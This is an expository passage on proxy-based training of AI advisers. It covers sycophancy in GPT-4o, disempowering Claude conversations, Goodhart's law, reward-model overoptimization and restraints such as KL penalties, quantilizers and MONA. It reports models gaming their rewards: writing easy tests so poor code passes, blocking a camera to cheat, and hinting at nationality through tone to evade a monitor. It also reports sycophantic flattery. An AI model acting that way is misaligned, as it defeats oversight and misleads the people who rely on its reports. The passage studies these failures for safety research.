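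The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, and its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how a small shift in weights can favor the sycophantic answer. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, while thumbs ratings score the agreeable one 0.5 higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on thumbs ratings, the frank answer scores 0.06 higher overall, but with 70% on the primary signal, the agreeable answer scores 0.01 higher.

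The tests before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also liked the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users. But that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had the same blind spot as the new training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

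This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the update's changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks several changes may have contributed. But the episode shows that a harmful adviser can get through an ordinary release process when most of the evidence in its favour is people's first impressions.

### How people rated disempowering conversations

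In *Who's in Charge?*, a later study from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) connect ratings to signs of what users did next. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. They used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% for education and careers.

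To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user took on a value judgement that was not their own | Below average |
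| Signs that the user acted against their own values | Below average |

People in the last group had often sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The change from high to low ratings looks like the one in the shopping experiment, but part of it follows from the method. The classifier often labelled users as having acted against their values because they expressed regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

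The people who adopted false beliefs are a greater problem for hindsight feedback, because hindsight corrects a rating only if the rater learns the truth. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed and continued to rate the conversations highly. The results had arrived, but the users had not recognised them as bad.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the average answer. That is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but developers could not rely on this reward model to prevent disempowering answers.

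### Training that hides its own failures

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that training on human ratings is not only inaccurate but also makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. This undermines the usual way engineers improve a design, which is to try it, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while the remaining faults become harder to detect. Similarly, training on ratings discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they systematically overlook. The model needs neither an intention to deceive nor great ability for this to happen.

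OpenAI saw the problem with GPT-4o within days because flattery is conspicuous once millions of people encounter it. This is compatible with Wentworth's concern, which is about the faults that remain after a developer has trained the conspicuous ones away. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, subtler manipulation followed filtering, which fits his account. His example of a slow fault is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's minds. The damage took decades of large-scale use to show, and no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

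He goes too far in calling rating-based training "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods, because any incomplete check has the same effect. A software test suite, for instance, lets through exactly the bugs it does not test for. Hindsight feedback also made faults easier to see in the shopping experiment, and the chatbots became more truthful. His argument is strongest where raters never learn the result, as with preschool, and where a developer uses the same ratings to train and check the adviser.

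### What developers have changed, and a proposal for more

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Days later it added that it would include tests for sycophancy in its release process and would block a release over worrying behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. The later promise addresses the mistake directly, but the first still relies on satisfaction, and the people with false beliefs stayed satisfied.

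According to Sharma and colleagues, developers were also training on examples generated from written principles by early 2026, but human feedback was still central. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards worked mainly on single exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over many conversations. It suggested studying users over time.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to go further and offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to use this mode and whether the assistant should comply, think along with them or challenge them, and they could overrule it. With users' consent, developers would follow up days or weeks later with established questionnaires and questions about regret or progress. They would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and would train it on them only after validating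 them.

The proposal includes three training signals, listed from least to most expensive. A developer could score individual replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as offering emotional support without endorsing the user's beliefs. It could train a model to predict later outcomes from part of a conversation. Or it could collect the actual outcomes and use them to compare whole conversations. The prediction model is in effect a surrogate index for conversations, so it would need similar assumptions.

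Anderson and colleagues agree with critics that noise and privacy are real difficulties for follow-ups, but point out that developers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Other critics would keep the training as it is and change only the product around it, but Anderson and colleagues think a model trained for approval would continue to counteract such changes.

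Their case is convincing for advice whose effects show within weeks, such as how to handle a quarrel. For a choice of career, a rating given after a month is still mostly a guess, only slightly better informed than one given on the first day. Missing replies can also skew the results. If half of all users are satisfied, and 80% of those reply but only 20% of the others do, 80% of the replies come from satisfied users.

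### Choosing who rates, when and with what information

| Rater and time | What the rater knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | The conversation | The adviser can raise expectations |
| The user, after a simulated result | A predicted result for the chosen option | The adviser learns to recommend what the simulator overrates |
| The user, weeks later | The first effects of the decision | Few may reply, and late effects are missing |
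| The user, decades later | The life that followed | The rating comes too late for training, and the user's values may have changed |
| An expert, at once | The conversation and the relevant research | Experts are expensive and may share the adviser's mistakes |

In every row, the rater sees at most one course of events, so none of these ratings can replace a trial that compares advised people with others. The choice of rater also determines whose interests count. The official who asks about preschool will remember whether the advice was easy to defend to a minister, while parents will know whether the hours suited them. Some people affected by the advice have no way to rate it, such as a four-year-old in preschool or a partner who receives a message drafted by Claude.

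For the preschool adviser, the ministry could reasonably use immediate ratings only for what officials can judge at once, such as clarity. A year later, it could show officials the actual costs and attendance and ask them to rate the advice again. Experts who know the research could assess the reasoning behind the long-term claims.

### Signs that ratings and results have parted

The most direct sign is a fall in people's ratings once they learn what happened. In the shopping study, the average rating fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and barely changed for the other. This check needs far fewer people than a trial of earnings would. If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an average fall of half a point takes about 71 people ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.5)² ≈ 71).

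A developer can also check whether the highest-rated conversations led to the best results. For the hindsight-trained chatbot, immediate ratings and true utility rose together. For the other chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation, so a customer's high rating was no evidence that they had bought the right thing. Returned purchases and abandoned courses are also warning signs if ratings stay high.

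Averages can hide the problem, so developers should compare how the adviser treats different kinds of user, and give it the same question from a confident person and from a dependent one. They should also investigate when a model scores well but people who have used it at length are uneasy about it, as OpenAI's testers were. People who have adopted a false belief may never lower their ratings, so someone has to check the adviser's factual claims without relying on the user's opinion.

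The ministry can apply these checks to outcomes that are known early. If the adviser predicted that 90% of places would be filled and only 60% are, officials will see that it oversells and can trust its claims about adult earnings less. If the places do fill, officials will learn only that the adviser predicts enrolment well, not that it can predict how a child's life will go.

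## Deciding how hard to optimise a proxy

Suppose the education ministry has chosen a proxy for its preschool adviser, such as an index that predicts earnings at 35. The developer must still decide how hard to push the adviser towards high scores. The simplest method, *best-of-n*, is to have the model write n candidate programmes and keep the one with the highest score, so a larger n means harder optimisation. Reinforcement learning also pushes the adviser towards high scores. A useful proxy can improve the advice if the developer optimises hard enough, but optimising too hard can make the advice worse than not optimising at all.

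### What selection on a proxy buys

If candidates' true values and proxy scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the candidate with the best proxy score out of n has an expected true value ρ × mₙ standard deviations above the average candidate's. Here mₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

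With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 100 programmes by the proxy gains 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for perfect selection. Choosing the best of 10,000 gains 1.93, compared with 3.85. The proxy gap widens, but the chosen programme still improves, so harder optimisation always helps under these assumptions. However, considering a hundred times as many candidates adds only about 0.7 standard deviations.

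The winner will also fall short of its score. If the proxy is the true value plus independent noise that averages zero, a correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of the true value. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a candidate's expected lead over the average is its lead in score multiplied by

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)),

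which here is one quarter. If the index predicts that the chosen programme will raise earnings by 8% more than the average candidate would, the ministry should expect 2%.

This shortfall is the mildest of four types of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

| Type | What goes wrong | Preschool example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top score partly reflects lucky errors | A programme wins because its pilot happened to enrol able children |
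| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the true outcome at extreme scores | Some test practice helps children learn, but a whole day of it does not |
| Causal | Something else drives both the proxy and the outcome | Paying families for attendance, when family support is what raises earnings |
| Adversarial | The system manipulates the proxy | The adviser coaches schools on what assessors look for |

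If the only problem is regressional and the errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a better programme on average. Each of the other types of problem can cancel the gain or turn it into a loss.

### When a few errors are enormous

Even purely random errors can cancel the gain if a few of them are large enough. Suppose a model estimates a programme's value exactly 999 times in 1,000, but once in 1,000, at random, overestimates it by an enormous and unpredictable amount. A programme with such an error scores higher than every programme without one, but its expected true value is only average. Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates therefore gains mₙ × 0.999ⁿ on average.

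| Candidates | Gain from a noisy proxy (correlation 0.5) | Gain from an exact proxy with rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The proxy with rare errors is much better than the other for choosing among 100 candidates, but worthless for choosing among 10,000. A developer who checked its estimates for 50 programmes would have about a 95% chance of finding no errors.

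Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Their proxy equals the true value plus an independent error, and they keep only the options that score above some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has sufficiently lighter tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the kept options back to the average of all options. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept options rises without limit.

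Long horizons make heavy-tailed errors more likely. When a projection multiplies 31 yearly growth factors, each slightly wrong, its error can be roughly lognormal, which is a heavy-tailed distribution.

Extreme selection on a proxy can fail even when its errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but the noise is wide enough that almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre options, so extreme selection again gains nothing.

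### The 2022 experiment on overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimise a reward model too hard. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and optimised GPT-3 language models against these proxies.

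To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer y and π₀(y) is the original model's probability. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

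The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| n | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 150 samples. The proxy's own score keeps rising past that point, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of runs with n up to 60,000.

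With the same constants, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d = e³, or about 20. This peak does not make reinforcement learning safer, because the method moves a model much further for the same gain and distances are not comparable between methods.

Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Retraining the proxy on fresh answers should therefore help. If a developer retrains it k times, at equal intervals of distance, the paper's formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same, which has not been tested.

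The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so these curves may not hold for systems that can.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the curve's shape.

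The amount of preference data matters more than the 2022 curves could show. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data cannot support further optimisation. They tested the data half of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so that test barely separates the two, though results for larger proxies favoured the square root.

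Either way, safety improves slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, a developer needs a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution, which is similar to the calculation for 100 candidate programmes.

Training on a proxy can also work well. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide which experiment an AI research agent should run next. They rewarded the model for improving a proxy score during each project and applied a separate gold evaluation only after the final submission. The gold results improved in all four research settings, which included physics discovery and neural network design. But in these settings, the researchers could compute a gold result soon after each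 project and confirm that training on the proxy had worked.

### Stopping without seeing the true outcome

In each of these experiments, researchers used a gold score to tell success from failure. The ministry's equivalent is how the children's lives have turned out at 35, so it cannot watch for the peak and stop there. It has to choose a stopping point in advance, and some mistakes in that choice do more harm than others.

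Suppose the ministry uses best-of-n and believes that a = 1 and b = 0.25, so it stops at d = 2. If b is really 0.5, the gain at that point is 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0, so the optimisation has achieved nothing. If the ministry instead believes b is 0.5 and stops at d = 1, but b is really 0.25, it gains 0.75 out of a possible 1. When b is uncertain, stopping early therefore gives up a little possible gain to avoid the risk of a larger loss.

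A panel of experts could serve as the gold standard, but their verdict is only a better proxy, and optimisation can go wrong in whatever way the panel does. The ministry could instead estimate a and b from old programmes with known adult results, though, as with the library of indices, it would need enough programmes that resemble the new candidates. It could use the law that Aouad and colleagues propose to work out how its limit should grow with more data, but not where the limit should start. The starting point depends on how far comparisons made for one question carry over to another, which their theory takes as given.

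### Staying close to a trusted baseline

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. It determined how far training went but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

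The penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives one answer in a million a score of a million points. Making that answer ten times as likely raises the average score by 9 but adds only about 0.000014 to the KL divergence, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can achieve any average score at an arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than before.

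They found little sign of this problem in two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly normally distributed. They also searched for text that one of these models overrated, and calculated that using the best example in 1% of answers would add about 13 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average reward. Their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A developer could rule the problem out by capping the score, but then a share-trading system, for example, could be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

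KL penalties in RLHF also compare individual actions, but harm can build up over many of them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the baseline's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They propose penalising differences from the baseline in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions.

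Their theory assumes that, in situations the baseline reaches, the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward. They prove that

(true gain) ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the baseline, in standard deviations. The χ² divergence measures how much more often the new policy reaches certain situations than the baseline, and it penalises large departures far more than KL does. If a policy's proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, it is certain to beat the baseline.

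That guarantee is hard to obtain. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and with r = 0.5 it has to be more than 87% of √χ² for the guarantee to apply. The proof also covers only policies limited to actions the baseline might take, so it doesn't apply to an entirely new kind of preschool.

In simulations, the method did better than its guarantee. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

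| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy with χ² restraint | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without restraint, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, and drivers on the ramps never got onto the motorway. The restrained policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control.

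The task most like the ministry's is pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political harm lockdowns cause. Staying close to the baseline policy prevented the damage but achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement, because the baseline was poor and most of its faults remained.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. The ministry could not do this because it cannot measure the true reward directly. The paper's theory suggests a strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so estimating it also requires data on the true reward. The ministry could estimate r from the records of people who are now 35, if it trusts that the same correlation holds for today's children.

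### Choosing at random among good options

Another restraint is to rank the baseline's options by the proxy and pick one at random from, say, the top tenth, instead of taking the highest-ranked one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 and called such a system a *quantilizer*. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was under the baseline. If the baseline would choose a disastrous programme once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100,000, however highly the proxy ranks it.

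In the example with rare, enormous errors, one candidate in 1,000 has an error, so only 1% of the candidates in the top tenth have one. Picking at random from that tenth gains about 1.74 standard deviations. Taking the top scorer of 100 candidates gains more, 2.27, but that gain falls to zero as the model generates more candidates, while the gain from the random pick stays at 1.74. Being too selective brings the problem back, because nearly every candidate in the top thousandth has an error. Kwa and colleagues' result about rising thresholds also covers this case, since it applies to a system that picks at random among acceptable options.

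Picking at random from the top tenth, instead of taking the top scorer, gives up the most when the proxy is reliable. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5, the random pick gains an average of 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.93 for the top scorer out of 10,000. The random pick is also harder to defend politically, because a minister would have to explain why the government funded the programme that ranked seventh.

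### Using several proxies and penalising uncertainty

Averaging several proxies reduces the errors they do not share. If four proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.76. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by that average gives an expected gain of 1.90 standard deviations in true value, compared with 1.25 for a single proxy. But if half of each proxy's error variance comes from an error they all share, using four proxies raises the gain only to 1.48, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.59.

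Proxies are likely to share mistakes when developers train them all on the same ratings, or when every early measure misses the same part of a child's life. In a 2023 paper, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Collecting more proxies also costs more.

A developer can also subtract disagreement between proxies from the score. Suppose several models predict that a new kind of preschool will raise earnings by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between them. They predict 3% for home visits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1% for the new preschool and 2.5% for home visits, so the adviser recommends home visits.

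Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a cautious estimate of this kind can succeed where a plain one fails, provided the data cover the relevant options well enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similarly cautious method, robust optimisation, to the framework of Laidlaw and colleagues, picking the option whose worst case is best.

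The penalty counts against new programmes, because those are the ones on which the models' predictions differ. An adviser with a strong penalty would have rejected Perry and Abecedarian before anyone had tried them. The penalty also gives no protection when all the models are confidently wrong. The ministry may do best to use disagreement between models to decide what to test. A programme whose predictions have a high average and a wide spread deserves a pilot, even if it does not yet deserve national funding.

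### A theorem about catastrophe

All these restraints limit how well a system can pursue its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that some such limit is necessary, because a sufficiently capable system that maximises almost any fixed proxy will cause a catastrophe.

In the model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every possible outcome but can give the agent only a proxy. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. An objective is *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

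A result is catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the values achieved by two benchmark agents. The first agent knows nothing, so it achieves little and harms little, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second understands the world but maximises an arbitrary goal, so it remakes everything to suit that goal and leaves almost nothing the designer values.

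The theorem states how much the proxy must convey about the true reward to keep the agent at or above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is slightly more than the value of maximising an arbitrary goal, and p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome (or the largest such chance, if it varies). The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes are out of reach, so the proxy has to identify a long list of safe outcomes for at least one to be available.

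With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take more than 7,000 times as many comparisons as Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset contains. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text that language models learn from.

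Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals by assuming that one outcome may take terabytes to specify and that the list may contain millions or billions of outcomes. A critic could answer that the theorem counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, finding one takes fewer than seven bits. Finding one takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

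The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have equal rewards. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems wrong for broad goals. If one way of raising healthy children is unavailable, others usually remain. If the agent could reach a given group half the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 5.

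The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to how attainable it is, although people have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach. It also requires an agent that finds the exact maximum, whereas developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything once it is in use, but they leave open whether it might behave as though it were.

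Finally, the theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as people watch what the agent does, but the ministry would see the children's adult results too late to guide those updates. The frequent revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed have the same problem.

These objections weaken the prediction of catastrophe more than the case for restraint. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy containing very little information can improve on an uninformed agent if the designer limits optimisation by the right amount. However, their proof gives no way to find that amount without the true reward. Neither result applies to an objective that judges the agent's actions directly, whatever their consequences.

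## Rewarding the reasoning instead of the result

A developer who cannot wait 31 years to see the children's earnings can have someone judge the adviser's argument today. *Process-based training* rewards a system for the steps and reasons it gives, as a judge assesses them, rather than for what later happens. The judge can be a person, a panel or another model. This judge examines how the adviser reached its answer, whereas an official who rates a conversation mostly reacts to the answer itself.

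### One recommendation, trained in two ways

Suppose the adviser recommends preschool with home visits. In outcome-based training, the developer waits for the children's earnings, or predicts them with a surrogate index, and uses the result to make the whole answer more or less probable. The quality of the argument doesn't affect the reward, so the adviser can be rewarded for a lucky guess or lose reward for a careful analysis because a recession hit just as the children started work. In process-based training, an expert could review the argument in an afternoon.

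| Step in the adviser's argument | What a judge can check now |
|---|---|
| State the aim and the alternative | Whether they match the ministry's own |
| Find the relevant trials | Whether any are missing, such as Tennessee's |
| Decide how far each trial applies | Whether the comparison children stayed at home or went to another preschool |
| Combine the trials into a forecast | Whether the arithmetic is right and the range wide enough |
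| Recommend a programme | Whether the recommendation follows from the forecast |

None of these checks shows that the children will earn more. They show whether a well-informed person would expect them to.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the research organisation Ought (2022) argued for training AI systems on their reasoning instead of their results. Developers can do this for tasks where they have no outcomes to train on, which Ought says include policy decisions. It also removes the outcome measure that a capable system might learn to game. Ought points out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was built from well-understood modules according to a well-understood plan.

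But engineers can test a telescope's modules on the ground, and few parts of social policy have been tested as thoroughly. Without such tests, a plausible argument can be disastrously wrong. Most experts in 1985 would probably have approved the reasoning behind the heart drugs, so a developer who rewarded arguments that experts approved would have trained an adviser to recommend drugs that killed people.

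A reader of Ought's essay objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying outcomes. This is reasonable when outcomes arrive soon, but not for preschool, where they can take decades to show.

The two methods can also be combined. Ought suggests that a business adviser could imitate decisions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, and use a predictor of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. The ministry could do the same with its surrogate index. If experts shortlist five programmes and the index is used to pick one, the choice is far less likely to be a programme whose score is greatly inflated by error than if the index ranked 10,000.

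### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to 2014, when Christiano described the *approval-directed agent*. In the version published on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano thinks the arrangement is still useful because Hugh rarely has to rate anything in person. A ministry could pay a panel to spend a month on each of a few hundred policy questions, train a reward model on the panel's verdicts, and use that model for every other question. Hugh can also use assistants and computers, or rate many small decisions instead of one large one.

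Hugh's ratings also need to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for a collapse, −1 for a detour and 0 for a safe crossing, driving across has an expected rating of −10, which is worse than −1, so Arthur takes the detour. A judge of policy advice should therefore not simply reward whichever programme is most likely to be best.

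Christiano expected a careless overseer to produce a careless agent rather than a malicious one, and thought people would soon notice. He also recognised that an agent that maximises ratings might seek out actions its overseer overrates because he does not understand them, and later experiments support that concern.

### How MONA limits planning

A system rewarded for good steps can still use those steps to game a later reward. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes which rewards can influence each step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

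In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a* in situation *sᵢ* that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) rⱼ ], summed over all later steps j > i.

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected sum of later rewards, each discounted by γ per step. Under MONA, the system instead learns to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is again the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. Training does not credit an action with rewards from later steps, so it can only encourage long-term planning that makes sense to the overseer.

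Suppose the preschool adviser first proposes how to measure success and then designs a programme, which the ministry scores on that measure. The overseer gives 0.8 to a broad set of measures and 0.6 to a test of letter recognition, which is valid but narrow. The programme would later score 0.5 on the broad measures and 0.9 on the letter test. Ordinary training, with γ = 1, adds the scores from both steps, so proposing the letter test earns more reward, 1.5 against 1.3. MONA rewards the proposal only with the overseer's score, so proposing the broad measures earns more.

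Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which a system could cheat in this way, and gave both training methods the same rewards.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hinted at nationality through the summary's tone | Decided about as well as possible without nationality |
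| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The loan task is the most worrying for anyone who plans to judge written reasons. The researchers built the data so that cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A judge who read these summaries one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

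The researchers built these small tasks to bring out the problem. The two with language models had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data that the original team released for a neural-network version of the camera task. In that data, the ordinary system cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA system never did. Heath did not retrain either system, so the check confirms the published figures but is not an independent replication.

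### What the overseer must not see

MONA works only if approval does not depend on what the action leads to. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish each case and used its result as the approval. The model in training again learned to cheat, by slanting its summaries so that the frozen model picked up on nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed. Hindsight ratings helped with a chatbot that misdescribed a television in one conversation. MONA cannot prevent that, because a single misleading answer can earn high approval straight away. It helps when an early step corrupts the evaluation of a later one, so it offers little protection with an adviser that answers one question and stops, but would matter more with one that spent years choosing which data the ministry collects and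 then reporting on its own programmes.

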